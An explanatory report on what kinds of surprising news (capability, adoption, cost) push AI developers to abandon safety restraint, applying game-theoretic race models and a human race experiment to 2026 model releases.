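# Capability surprise versus adoption surprise as triggers of AI racing

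## The kinds of surprising news and what restraint means

In writing on AI governance, racing means developing or releasing an AI system faster, or with fewer safety checks, because of what a rival does or may do. Rivals can be governments or companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind in the West or DeepSeek and Moonshot in China. None of them sees much of what the others are building, so they act on news such as a launch, a test score, a user count or a price list. Most of this news is roughly what people in the field expected. Occasionally it comes as a shock, and an executive or official may respond by cutting a safety review short or dropping a plan to go slowly.

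A capability surprise is news that a system can do more than a given observer expected at that date. An adoption surprise is news that far more people or firms use a system than the observer expected. ChatGPT, the chatbot that OpenAI released in November 2022, was mainly an adoption surprise. A cost surprise is news that a known level of capability costs much less to build or run than the observer expected. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, was mainly a cost surprise. Which kind does most to make developers abandon caution is an open question.

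All three definitions mention an observer because a surprise is the difference between the value in the news and the value a particular person or group expected. Researchers who have worked with a model for a year may find nothing new in a product that uses it, while investors who had never heard of the model rush to buy or sell shares. The claim "the industry was surprised" is therefore too vague to check without knowing who expected what. It also matters whether the surprised people can change a release date. News that surprises only investors can still affect a laboratory through its funding, even if the laboratory's staff expected it.

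### One release, five questions

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which came out on 3 September 2026, shows how many separate things a single release can be news about.

One kind of surprising news is about what a system can do. How capable GPT-6 Astra appeared depended on the index. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* put Astra first on a general capability index with 166 points, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 with 164. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) gave it 61 on a different index, the same score as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

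How many people use a model is separate from what it can do, and hardly anyone used GPT-6 Astra on launch day. In its *GPT-6 Astra* announcement, OpenAI opened the model to a limited set of organizations first and promised it to paying ChatGPT users over the following days. Any adoption surprise therefore had to come after the capability news.

OpenAI charged two and a half times as much per token (the fragment of text used as the unit of billing) for Astra as for GPT-5.6 Sol. But Artificial Analysis found that Astra needed only a third as many tokens on coding tasks, so at the highest effort setting it cost about the same to run on them. A customer who saw only the price list would have expected a much larger bill for that work.

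Surprises also differ in who can copy the system. OpenAI sells access to Astra but keeps the model private. A developer that releases a model's weights (its trained parameters) lets anyone run and modify it, as DeepSeek did with R1. Such a release changes the number of competitors as well as how good the best one is.

The last kind of surprising news is a change in which company is ahead. 李 (2026) noted in *刚刚，GPT-6 Astra降世！AGI测试干到几乎满分* that Anthropic had launched Fable 5.1 only on 2 September. Its overall lead therefore lasted about a day, though it stayed ahead on software engineering, where Lee gave Fable 5.1 a score of 167 and Astra 164. Short leads are normal. According to the July issue of Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), GPT-4 held the top position for roughly a year from March 2023, and the longest lead since then, by OpenAI's o1, was a little over three months. An observer who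 knows this history should expect companies to be overtaken regularly. A change of leader can result from a very small gain in capability, even if it makes a good headline.

### Overhang

Overhang is capability that already exists but that few people yet use. The obstacle may be price, a waiting list, an awkward interface or people not knowing the capability exists. Once a developer removes it, use can climb quickly even though the model is no better than it was the week before. People who had judged AI by what they saw around them then revise their opinion all at once. This is how existing capability can cause a shock, and why ChatGPT could startle companies that had comparable models in their laboratories. Such a company learns about the demand for its unreleased model and what the model might have earned, and holding it back suddenly looks like lost revenue.

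Caution can add to an overhang. Before any public release, Anthropic let selected partners use Claude Mythos Preview, a model that can find software flaws on its own. Epoch AI reported that 21 notable organizations disclosed around 1,500 serious vulnerabilities in June 2026, more than three and a half times the monthly record from before Mythos. Most people could see the effects of that capability before they could try the model.

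An overhang is easy to overestimate, though. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of them, including the two with the highest capability scores, met Epoch's standard for an employee. In *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, Mowshowitz (2026) judged that Fable 5.2 is not appreciably better than Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 for most purposes. Some of the gap between models' scores and what people do with them is a real shortfall in usefulness, which a better interface or a lower price will not turn into sudden adoption.

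### What restraint consists of

Restraint means giving up speed for the sake of safety. A developer can show restraint at several stages between first planning a model and selling it, and racing has a different effect at each stage.

A company can finish a model and withhold it from everyone or from most people. Anthropic introduced Claude Fable 5 as a Mythos-class model that it had "made safe for general use". It kept to this arrangement in November 2026, when Linford (2026) reported in *Anthropic opens Fable 5.2 as checkable proof reshapes trust* that all paying customers got Fable 5.2, while Mythos 5.2, the same model without the safeguards, went only to vetted groups. Under pressure from a rival, a company in this position can vet more groups, weaken the safeguards or shorten the wait before release without appearing to reverse itself dramatically.

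Racing compresses the safety review, the set of tests that a model has to go through before release. The tests may still take place, but in fewer days or with a launch date that nobody intends to move. OpenAI published its assessment of Astra's security capabilities two days before the launch, according to 李, and Astra was the first of its models to reach the "Critical" level for cyberattack skills in the company's own framework. That left outsiders little time to object. But we can't tell from the publication date how long OpenAI's staff had been testing, which we would need to know to say whether competition had shortened the review.

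A company can commit in writing to test further, add safeguards, or stop when a model crosses some threshold. A company in a race can break that commitment openly, or it can take the milder step of rewriting the threshold or interpreting a borderline result generously. Written commitments leave the best evidence of any form of restraint because the old and new versions are both dated.

The earliest form of restraint is slower development, in which a company postpones a training run or moves people and chips from building models to safety work. Pacing is the sustained version, and means developing no faster than safety work can keep up with. Slower development is also the hardest form of restraint to observe, because outsiders can't tell a postponed training run from one that was never planned. If racing ends this kind of restraint, they may see no sign of it until the next model arrives early.

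In all of these cases, a delay may not be the developer's choice. In mid-2026 the US government restricted access to both Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76* recounts that Anthropic announced on 30 June that the government had lifted the limits on Fable 5, and that Anthropic restored the model worldwide a day later. The interruption is not evidence of caution at Anthropic, nor is the model's return evidence of racing. Companies also release models early because customers are waiting or money is short, so calling a release racing requires showing that the company would not have hurried without the rival.

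The kind of surprise matters more now that AI systems have begun to speed up AI research. Linford (2026) reported in *Quantum proof marks a threshold as Anthropic's pace doubles* that outside evaluators found Anthropic's pace had doubled. How to keep developers cautious through this period depends on which kind of news breaks their caution. If it is capability news, trustworthy outside testing might help by stopping companies from overrating a rival's lead. Testing does little against adoption news, which makes companies fear losing customers. An understanding about release dates or a patient set of investors would help more in that case. Cost news brings in new competitors, so an agreement among the three or four largest companies covers less of the field. Lessons from ChatGPT or DeepSeek may not apply to an AI that accelerates research inside one company, because such an AI at first has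 no public users and no price.

### Measuring a surprise

Capability is the easiest of the three to measure, because there is a written record of what was expected. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* combines many benchmarks (standard sets of test questions and tasks) into a single scale. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scores 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150. Epoch AI found that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models (models that work through a problem at length before answering). Scores for models without that ability had risen by 6 points a year. Epoch AI (2026) repeated the 14-point figure on a page updated on 5 November 2026. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November, according to *Claude Fable 5.2 Tops AI Index as MMLU Loses Relevance* (Voss, 2026).

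Fable 5.2 scored 174. The previous high, according to Epoch AI's newsletter of 11 November, was GPT-6 Astra's 169. Between the two releases lay 67 days, and at 14 points a year the expected gain over that time is

14 × 67 / 365 ≈ 2.6 points.

The actual gain was 5 points. The surprise was therefore about 2.4 points, or two months' progress at the usual rate.

The size of the surprise depends on what the observer expected. The trend line that Epoch AI fitted to its 1 September data passes through about 167.9 on 9 November. Fable 5.2's score of 174 was 6.1 points above that line, which would not reach 174 until about mid-April 2027.

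| What the observer expected for 9 November | Expected score | Surprise |
|---|---|---|
| Astra's record still stands | 169 | 5 points |
| Astra's record plus 67 days of trend | 171.6 | 2.4 points |
| The trend line from 1 September | 167.9 | 6.1 points |

The second and third rows differ because Astra, at 169, was already well above the line. Anyone who had taken that score into account in September had less reason to be surprised in November. For the third observer, the news was unusual but not outlandish. Epoch AI's 90% prediction interval for a new record-holder ended at about 173.9 on that date, which implies roughly a one in twenty chance of a score this high. Large steps between records have also been rare. Of the twelve between September 2024 and June 2026, only the 6-point step to o1 in December 2024 was larger than 5 points.

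These are small differences on a noisy scale. Lee had scored the same Astra at 166, presumably because Epoch AI re-estimates its scores as new test results come in, and that 3-point revision is larger than the 2.4-point surprise. Subtracting 166 from 174 would mix two editions of the index. The rate is also debatable, since Epoch AI has elsewhere dated the acceleration to April 2024, and changing the starting point changes the slope of the line. Fable 5.2 seems to have been a moderate capability surprise, but the data don't support a more exact figure.

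DeepSeek-R1's capability looks ordinary in the same data. It scored 139.7 in January 2025, three points below o1, which had been out for a month. People who had expected much less of a Chinese laboratory could still have been surprised, but the index does not measure expectations.

For cost, the natural baseline is the price of reaching a fixed score, projected forward at its past rate of decline. But estimates of that rate vary widely. Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, measured a fall of about 47% a quarter since 2023, or 13-fold a year. *The Price of Progress* (2025) put it at 5- to 10-fold a year. Epoch AI's analysis of six benchmarks found rates from 9-fold to 900-fold a year, depending on the level of performance.

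The choice has large effects. Roodman and Bye (2026) estimate in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* that in January 2025 a model in OpenAI's o3 series could score 75% on a set of doctoral-level science questions for about 30 cents a question. Eighteen months at 5-fold a year would bring that down to 2.7 cents, and at 13-fold to about 0.6 cents. GPT-5.6 Luna did it in under 18 months for 0.04 cents, a drop that Tabarrok (2026) puts at roughly 725-fold in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*. Even an observer who expected the 13-fold yearly fall would have overestimated the price by a factor of about 15. Somebody picked this example afterwards, and it probably makes the fall look unusually large, but cost surprises consist of such cases. These figures all concern the price of running a model. Developers seldom publish what a particular model cost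 to build, so an outsider's expectation about that is mostly a guess.

Expectations about adoption are even harder to establish. The best baseline would be the developer's own forecast of users before launch or, failing that, the computing capacity it set aside for them. Analysts' published forecasts would show what investors expected, and the early growth of earlier consumer products would give a rough outside comparison. But companies keep their forecasts private, outsiders can't forecast demand for a product they haven't heard of, and a new type of product has no obvious predecessor. There is also no settled unit of adoption, and counting registered accounts, weekly users or paying firms can lead to quite different conclusions. So the expectation usually has to be inferred from what people say afterwards, when they already know how many users there were and have good reason to remember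 either being astonished or having predicted it.

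## What formal models of a race predict for each kind of news

We cannot predict how a developer will respond to a surprise from its size alone. Claude Fable 5.2 scored a few points above trend in November 2026, and a rival's managers could have taken that as a reason to hurry or a reason to be afraid. Economists who model races specify what each competitor earns, how much a disaster would hurt it and what it can see of the others, and then work out which plans no competitor would gain by changing alone. Their models have no variable for surprise, so to apply one we have to decide which of its quantities a piece of news would change. Much of the prediction depends on that decision.

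### Two firms and a safety threshold

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) has the model that best fits the question. It examines when two profit-seeking firms would slow AI development to a safe pace without a government forcing them to.

Each firm chooses a speed of development at every moment, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (as fast as possible). Its capability is the total of its past speeds, so capability never falls, and a firm that has paused can start again. Safety, meaning the state of alignment research or of institutions' preparations, advances at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1 that neither firm controls. Its current level is the safety threshold. A firm is racing when it develops at speed 1, and two firms are pacing when both stay at the threshold by developing at speed g.

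A firm with capability A, whose rival has capability B, earns profit at the rate

exp(αA − βB).

Here α measures how much a firm gains from its own progress and β how much it loses from its rival's. With α = 2, an extra 0.1 of capability raises profit by about 22%. Since α is larger than β, both firms earn more when they advance together. Development costs nothing, and the firms discount future profit at rate r.

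A disaster can occur only while the more capable firm is above the threshold, and it would permanently end both firms' profits. The hazard λ is the chance per unit of time that this happens, given that it has not happened yet. In the general model, λ can grow with the distance above the threshold. In the simplest version, λ is constant above the threshold, and the results depend on how it compares with two numbers.

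Suppose both firms are on the threshold. If they race, their profits grow at the rate α − β under a constant hazard of λ. If they pace, profits grow more slowly, at g(α − β), but without risk. Racing therefore adds (1 − g)(α − β) to growth and λ to the hazard, and in the firms' calculations a point of hazard cancels a point of growth. Pacing together is better for both when λ is larger than

(1 − g)(α − β).

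Below this lower cutoff, no promise to pace can last. A firm that races alone faces the same hazard as if both raced, and earns at least as much, because a slower rival takes less business from it.

The upper cutoff concerns a firm that expects its rival to race whatever happens. Imagine that it is slightly ahead and on the threshold. If it slows from speed 1 to speed g for a moment, it escapes the hazard for that moment and gives up growth of

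(1 − g)α.

β does not appear in this expression because the rival does not slow down in return. When λ exceeds the expression's value, a firm gains by slowing down even if its rival does not, so a race in which both firms always go at full speed is not an equilibrium (a pair of plans that neither firm would gain by changing on its own).

With a constant hazard, only racing is stable below (1 − g)(α − β), both racing and pacing are stable from there up to (1 − g)α, and only pacing is stable above that. In the middle range both firms would prefer to pace, but each will race if it expects the other to. Fudenberg and Koh give an example, with a hazard that grows with distance, in which a firm with a small lead considers slowing down until its rival has caught up. If the rival then keeps racing, the leader's payoff from slowing down is 0.3396 per unit of initial profit, against 0.3448 from racing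 at once, so the leader races even though the difference is only 1.5%.

Fudenberg and Koh prove that, below the lower cutoff, firms that start tied on the threshold can't pace forever. To prove the stronger result that the firms race the whole time, whatever threats and promises the firms make, Fudenberg and Koh must also assume that firms discount the future heavily.

### Which quantity the news changes

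Fudenberg and Koh do not distinguish between kinds of news. The following example applies their model with illustrative numbers and is not one of their results. Let g = 0.5, α = 2, β = 1, r = 3, and the hazard be 0.7. The hazard then lies between the cutoffs of 0.5 and 1.0, so either outcome is possible. Per unit of current profit, pacing forever is worth 0.40 and racing forever is worth 0.37.

| What the firms learn | Change in the model | Hazard | Cutoffs | Stable outcomes |
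|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing new | None | 0.7 | 0.5 and 1.0 | Racing or pacing |
| Progress brings in more revenue than they thought | α rises to 2.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 and 1.3 | Racing |
| The technology is more dangerous than they thought | λ rises to 1.1 | 1.1 | 0.5 and 1.0 | Pacing |
| The whole market is twice as large | All profits double | 0.7 | 0.5 and 1.0 | Racing or pacing |
| A better rival takes more of their business | β rises to 1.4 | 0.7 | 0.3 and 1.0 | Racing or pacing |
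| Customers switch more readily to the better model | α rises to 2.6 and β to 1.6 | 0.7 | 0.5 and 1.3 | Racing or pacing |

Adoption news raises α if it leads a firm to expect that further progress will bring in more paying users. With α at 2.6, an extra 0.1 of capability raises profit by 30% instead of 22%. The lower cutoff moves above the hazard and pacing collapses, although nobody has learned anything about the danger or the rival's technology. But if a company clears an overhang with a better interface and millions of people arrive, it learns that the interface attracts users, not that a more capable model would attract still more, so α might stay the same.

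Doubling everyone's profits does not change the incentive to race, because it raises the value of racing, the value of pacing and the loss from a disaster in the same proportion. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, built a different model with the same property. In Gan's model, each laboratory keeps some value of its own if no disaster happens, and one of them also wins a commercial prize, with better odds the earlier it arrives. Gan measures the pressure to race by a hurdle, which is how much a month's delay must reduce the total hazard before a laboratory accepts the delay. With three laboratories and a prize worth three times what each keeps anyway, the hurdle is 8.3% a month. By Gan's formula, doubling both amounts leaves the hurdle unchanged, doubling only the prize raises it to about 10.8%, and doubling only what each laboratory keeps lowers it to about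 5.8%. The effect of adoption news on racing therefore depends on how much of the new revenue would go to whoever is ahead.

Both versions of this result depend on the assumption that money doesn't affect how fast a firm can go. Development is free in Fudenberg and Koh's model, and Gan's laboratories have a given supply of computing power. A real company that needs investors to pay for its next training run can speed up once a bigger market has persuaded them to invest. Adoption news could therefore still cause racing by making it easier to raise money, an effect neither model includes.

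Stronger rivalry (a higher β) reduces the lower cutoff, because when both firms slow down, each avoids more of the damage that the other's progress would have done. But customers who leave one firm usually go to the other, so α will tend to rise along with β. If both rise by 0.6, the lower cutoff returns to its original value and the upper one increases, so it takes more danger than before to rule out racing.

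Capability news is harder to fit into the model. If a rival's model does something alarming and both firms conclude that the hazard is 1.1, pacing is the only outcome left. Fear leads the firms to pace because the disaster would end their own profits and waiting for safety to catch up removes the danger. The firms in the model do not care about harm to anyone else, and Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if they did. The model also uses the same λ for both firms, so it does not cover news that frightens only one of them.

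Impressive capabilities usually suggest both revenue and danger. The effect on the lower cutoff depends on whether λ rises by more than (1 − g) times the rise in α, which is half the rise in α in the example. With α at 2.6, a hazard of 0.8 would be just enough to keep pacing possible. A demonstration that excites customers and mildly worries engineers could therefore push the firms toward either pacing or racing.

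A surprise can also reveal that the leading AI model is already well past the safety threshold. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, tied firms pause and wait for safety only up to a certain distance above the threshold. Beyond that distance they race, because waiting would sacrifice too much growth and still leave them exposed to the hazard. The distance is about 0.035 units of capability with the original numbers and about 0.084 with a hazard of 1.1. Firms will accept a longer wait after news that makes the technology look more dangerous, but they may see no use in waiting after news that the industry passed the safe point long ago.

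### Cheating and the monitoring lag

So far we have assumed that each firm immediately sees what the other is doing. In reality, a company may work with a model internally for months before outsiders can test it. Fudenberg and Koh add a monitoring lag of fixed length L between a firm's internal progress and the moment others can observe it. A new model earns money, creates risk and becomes visible only after L has passed. The threat of a race keeps both firms pacing. Each firm develops at speed g as long as everything it has seen is consistent with the other doing the same, and otherwise it races from then on.

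A firm that cheats can race for a period L before its rival responds, and it ends up with a lasting lead of (1 − g)L. Let B(L) be what cheating is worth (B is a payoff here, not the rival's capability). Part of it comes from the period in which the rival still paces, and the rest from the period after the rival has found out and started to race. Let P(0) be the value of pacing for two firms on the threshold, which is 1/(r − g(α − β)). Pacing survives if B(L) is no larger than P(0), so the longest lag it can survive is the one at which

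B(L) = P(0).

With a constant hazard, Fudenberg and Koh's expression for B(L) simplifies to

B(L) = 1/a − (1/a − 1/b) exp(−aL),

where a = r − α + gβ + λ and b = r − α + β + λ. In the example a is 2.2 and b is 2.7. With no lag, cheating is worth 1/b, or 0.37, which is less than the 0.40 from pacing. As the lag grows, the value of cheating climbs toward 1/a, or 0.45, and it reaches 0.40 when L is about 0.20. The cheat's lasting lead is then about 0.1 units of capability. That brings in 10% more profit than it would earn at the same capability with its rival level.

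News that changes α or λ only slightly can move this limit a lot. If α is 2.2 instead of 2, the longest lag falls to about 0.09. If λ is 0.8 instead of 0.7, it rises to about 0.35. Either change leaves the firms in the middle range, where pacing is possible if everyone can see everything, but with an actual lag of 0.15, the rise in α ends pacing. When α and β both rise by 0.6, the lower cutoff stays the same, but the longest lag falls from 0.20 to 0.11 because a hidden lead now takes more business from the rival. At a hazard of 1.0 or more, pacing survives any lag. The model's unit of time is how long a firm at full speed takes to gain one unit of capability, so these lags can be compared with each other but not read as months.

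Because of the lag, capability news can also be evidence of what a rival has been doing. Suppose two companies have agreed to pace, and one of them releases a model well beyond what pacing would have produced. The other may conclude that progress is more dangerous than anyone thought, in which case λ goes up and pacing becomes easier to sustain. Or it may conclude that its rival must have been developing faster than g for at least as long as the lag. It then carries out its threat to race, though its estimate of the danger has not changed and may even be high. As long as λ is below the upper cutoff, racing is the best reply to a rival that will race regardless.

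In the model nobody misjudges which of these has happened, because each firm eventually sees exactly how capable its rival was. Real evidence is much worse, since a routine revision of a capability index can be larger than the surprise itself. Two companies that had promised to race at the first sign of cheating could easily start a race over a measurement error or an honest breakthrough. A more forgiving rule would let a real cheat go further before anyone responded. Fudenberg and Koh suggest shortening the lag with outside evaluators who work inside companies and follow their internal research, as the nonprofit METR does. That would matter most if a company's AI were secretly speeding up its research, since the company could then build a large lead within one lag.

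The result also assumes that internal models are harmless until the company deploys them. If a model could cause a disaster while its developer was still using it privately, racing in secret would expose the cheating company to that danger sooner, and B(L) would be smaller.

### Trust in the rival

Two months earlier, *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) had studied a simpler race in which each firm advances at full speed until it stops for good. Danger comes only from pushing the frontier forward, so it disappears once both firms have stopped. Stopping first is less attractive the longer the rival takes to notice. In the paper's numerical illustration, racing forever can sustain itself if this delay averages more than 15 units of time. This threshold moves in the same directions as the lag result above, falling to about 11 when α rises from 0.5 to 0.6 and increasing to 19 when the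 hazard rises from 1 to 1.2.

In the next version of the model, each firm is unsure what kind of rival it faces. A reasonable rival will stop if it learns that the other firm has stopped. Any other rival never stops, whatever it sees. An illustration with an average delay of two units implies that every equilibrium is an endless race if the chance of a reasonable rival is below about 9%. Between 9% and 17%, two reasonable firms may stop together at once or may never stop. Above 17%, a firm is willing to stop first if it thinks its rival is likely enough to hold out, and the chance that two reasonable firms race forever falls quickly as the chance of a reasonable rival rises. When the chance of a reasonable rival is 50%, the chance of an endless race between two reasonable firms is at most about 4%.

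These low thresholds come from an illustration in which firms are patient and the danger is extreme, so they are less reassuring than they look. The more useful lesson is that news can destroy trust without changing anything else. A company that discovers a rival's secret training run will think the rival is less likely to be reasonable, and may conclude that stopping is pointless. News about an unfamiliar competitor creates the same problem, because nobody knows yet what the newcomer would do.

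Faster news doesn't always help firms avoid a race. If there is about an 8% chance that a firm's rival is reasonable, two reasonable firms can agree to stop at the same moment when news takes more than roughly 2.3 units to arrive on average. When the average delay is between about 0.56 and 2.3 units, each firm is tempted to keep going until it has seen the other stop, so every equilibrium is a race. Stopping first becomes worthwhile only when the delay is below that range. Outside monitoring that is better than today's but still slow could therefore make matters worse between companies that deeply distrust each other.

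*Racing to Ruin*, by Fudenberg and Koh, also considers the case where existing systems remain dangerous after development stops. A firm then faces the current hazard whether or not it stops, so its restraint depends on how fast the hazard would grow if it kept developing. In this case, a discovery that AI is uniformly more dangerous than people had thought makes the race longer, because the firms have less of a future to protect. This reverses the table's prediction for capability news. Alarm can make firms reckless if they think the danger will remain after they stop, though it leads to restraint if stopping can still remove the danger.

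### Lower costs and more competitors

A fall in costs lets new developers enter the race, which a model with exactly two players cannot represent. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* and *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) both have two-player models, and the latter lists this restriction among its limitations.

With a small extension, the two-firm model can represent one effect of cheaper development. If computing or training becomes cheaper, a firm's top speed rises. If it rises from 1 to 1.25 in the earlier example while safety still advances at 0.5, the lower cutoff becomes 0.75. The hazard of 0.7 is now below the cutoff, so pacing is no longer stable. If safety research also speeds up by 25%, the cutoff is only 0.625 and pacing remains stable. Whether cheaper development undermines pacing in this way depends on whether safety researchers benefit from it as much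 as developers do.

The usual starting point for modeling new entrants is *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), which became a journal article in 2016. In the model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team receives a random capability between 0 and μ, then chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's project succeeds with a probability equal to its safety level and otherwise ends in disaster. When μ is large, differences in capability outweigh anything a team can gain by reducing safety. Enmity, e, measures how much a team minds losing. At e = 0 it doesn't care who succeeds, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

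Consider teams that know nobody's capability, including their own. A team that has chosen safety s and lowers it by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e to it. The cost is that it fails more often in the one case in n that it would have won anyway, which amounts to ε/n. The two balance when

s = μ/(en),

or at full safety if this comes to more than 1. More teams mean less safety, because each has a smaller chance of winning and so less to lose by taking risks.

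Armstrong and colleagues also solved the model for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. Their formulas give the following probabilities of disaster when enmity is 0.5.

| Teams | What each team knows | Skimping matters a lot (μ = 1) | Skill matters most (μ = 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Nothing | 0% | 0% |
| 5 | Nothing | 60% | 0% |
| 2 | Its own capability | 56% | 3% |
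| 5 | Its own capability | 72% | 1% |
| 2 | Everyone's capability | 42% | 10% |
| 5 | Everyone's capability | 67% | 22% |

Adding teams generally makes a disaster more likely, except when teams know only their own capability and skill matters most. Only weak teams take risks then, and a weak team seldom beats four others. But cost news would probably lower μ as well as raise n, since teams that no longer differ much in what they can afford will differ less in what they can build. This would move the industry toward the left-hand column, where the exception no longer holds.

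In Armstrong and colleagues' model, each team chooses once and can't respond to the others, and the number of teams is an input. The model doesn't include the price of entry, so the idea that cheaper AI leads to more teams is an added assumption. It is reasonable, but a low price might attract companies that only adapt and resell existing systems, and these would not count as teams in the model.

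Gan's model leads to a similar conclusion for a later period, between the first AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Two laboratories put 11% of their computing power into making models more capable, and the probability of catastrophe is 53%. With three laboratories, the figures are 50% and 75%. With four, they are 95%, the most the model allows, and 81%. Gan took the 75% from a published scenario, fitted the model to the 50%, and does not offer the figures as estimates. This pattern depends on the assumption that, at a given common pace, the industry's total hazard is the same however many laboratories there are, so each feels responsible for a smaller share as the number grows. If each laboratory instead adds a fixed hazard, the pressure to race is greatest with three and then eases. Total risk still rises with each added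 laboratory, up to the five that Gan calculated, because there are more places where something can go wrong.

In Gan's model, new laboratories bring their own computing power. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) instead divides a fixed pool of resources among more firms, and finds that the firms shift resources from safety to speed. Entry therefore looks harmful whether or not newcomers add to the industry's resources. In the 2026 model, giving each firm more resources, which is roughly what a fall in costs does for existing companies, always brings powerful AI sooner. It can make a disaster more or less likely, depending on whether the market is above or below a critical size.

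Gan's analysis of open source gives a reason to doubt that open weights are the worst kind of cost news, even though they give everyone a good model at once. If every laboratory published its findings about capabilities immediately, none could get ahead, and each would bear the whole effect of its research on the shared hazard. In the calibrated model, laboratories would then cut the share of computing power they devote to capability research from 50% to 0.06%, the level they would choose if they coordinated. As Gan points out, actual releases come after a delay, companies keep other research private, and foreign rivals read what they publish. A release of weights also shares less than Gan assumes, because it provides a finished model without all the knowledge needed to build the next one. The argument might apply to an industry that shared everything, but it gives little reason to expect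 calm after one company's release.

### What rivals learn about each other

Lower costs can also bring existing rivals closer together, and a leader often learns from a capability surprise that its rival is closer than it had thought. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) extends Armstrong and colleagues' model to study the effects of such discoveries. In the extended model, two states compete for a powerful military technology, and each gives up more performance in the race the more safety it chooses. The extension adds decisiveness, the extent to which a lead in performance determines who wins. When decisiveness is low, the weaker side often wins by luck.

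If the better performer always wins and each state knows the other's capability, the leader's safety level equals the gap between them divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1. With enmity at 0.9, a gap of 0.45 gives a safety level of 0.5, or a 50% chance of disaster if the leader wins. If news shrinks the gap to 0.09, that chance rises to 90%. News that widens the gap makes the race safer, because a state that knows it is far behind has little to gain from neglecting safety, so the leader can be careful and still win.

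Revealing capabilities therefore has two opposite effects, and decisiveness determines which is larger. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that public knowledge is usually safer than private knowledge, except when decisiveness is high. In the case they plot, private knowledge becomes safer at a decisiveness of 6, where a performance lead of 0.1 wins about 65% of the time. Information looks more harmful in the earlier work of Armstrong and colleagues, at least between bitter enemies, because they assumed that the better performer is certain to win.

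Capability news may also raise decisiveness by showing that a particular method works. Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate this with the atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists in several countries were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942 the uncertainty had narrowed enough for the United States to forecast how long the work would take. Secrecy and spending increased, and by 1944 spending on the project had reached 0.4% of national income. A surprise of this kind moves one competitor forward and also gives all of them reason to expect that spending on speed will now produce results.

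Their other examples suggest that demonstrations and boasts can have similar effects. After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957, President Eisenhower gave new priority to a delayed satellite project, and the United States had a satellite in orbit four months later. This fits the prediction for close rivals with public information. In the same period, Soviet leaders exaggerated their stock of long-range missiles, hoping the Americans would give up. Instead, the US Air Force believed it was far behind, and the United States built missiles quickly. When it learned the truth in 1961, it had 40 and the Soviet Union had 4. This fits the model's prediction that a state takes more risks when it can't see its rival's capability but thinks its own is low. The authors chose both cases to illustrate the theory, and domestic politics could explain much of what happened, so they are weak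 evidence for it, though the missile case does show that a government can respond to a capability its rival doesn't have.

In the basic model only the winner uses the technology, so only its safety matters. Emery-Xu and colleagues also consider a variant in which the loser's tests contribute to the risk. Each state then bears the full disadvantage of its own caution, while the benefit depends partly on the other state's caution, so both become less careful. When the winner's and loser's safety matter equally, enmity is 0.9 and neither state knows its capability, the formula gives a safety level 45% lower than in the basic model (provided neither level is at the maximum). This variant seems most relevant to cheap AI and open weights, which let developers who have lost the commercial race keep running dangerous systems.

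The models disagree about competitors who are behind. These competitors give up if they know that the gap is large, but take the most risks if they know only that they are weak. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe find in *Safety Not Guaranteed* (2022) that a laggard with low capability or only moderate hostility does not use a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader. If that is right, news that catching up has become easy is more dangerous for a laggard to receive than news that the leader has moved further ahead. People may not behave this way. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants who were behind were more likely to choose the unsafe option.

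## Experiments with people and language models in a simulated race

The firms in these models calculate what each plan is worth and pick the best. People under pressure might instead copy a rival, take extreme risks once they fall behind, or ignore a danger they know about. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han, July 2026), people played a simplified AI race for money.

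### The rules of the race

Fernández Domingos and Han recruited participants online and paired them as companies competing for "technological supremacy". In each round, both players simultaneously chose Safe or Unsafe development, then saw each other's choice and who was ahead. Safe moved a company forward by 1 step and Unsafe by 1.5. The race had a 20% chance of ending after the fifth round and after each later one, so nobody knew which round would be the last. The expected length was nine rounds.

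Unsafe development also earned players more points in each round. Two players who both chose Safe earned 1 point each, and two who both chose Unsafe earned 2 each. If one chose Safe and the other Unsafe, the Safe player earned 0.6 points and the Unsafe player 2.4. These amounts were small compared with the prize of 100 points, worth £2, for the player who was ahead at the end. Tied players split the prize.

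Choosing Unsafe development risked a setback that would wipe out everything the player had earned in the race. The risk was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. With a maximum of 60%, a player who chose Unsafe half the time faced a 30% risk. Only winners and tied players could suffer a setback, so losers kept their small earnings no matter how often they had chosen Unsafe.

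The expected earnings, in points, show what was at stake for players who never changed their choice.

| Player's choice in every round | Rival always Safe | Rival always Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 59 | 5 |
| Unsafe, maximum risk 10% | 109 | 61 |
| Unsafe, maximum risk 60% | 49 | 27 |
| Unsafe, maximum risk 90% | 12 | 7 |

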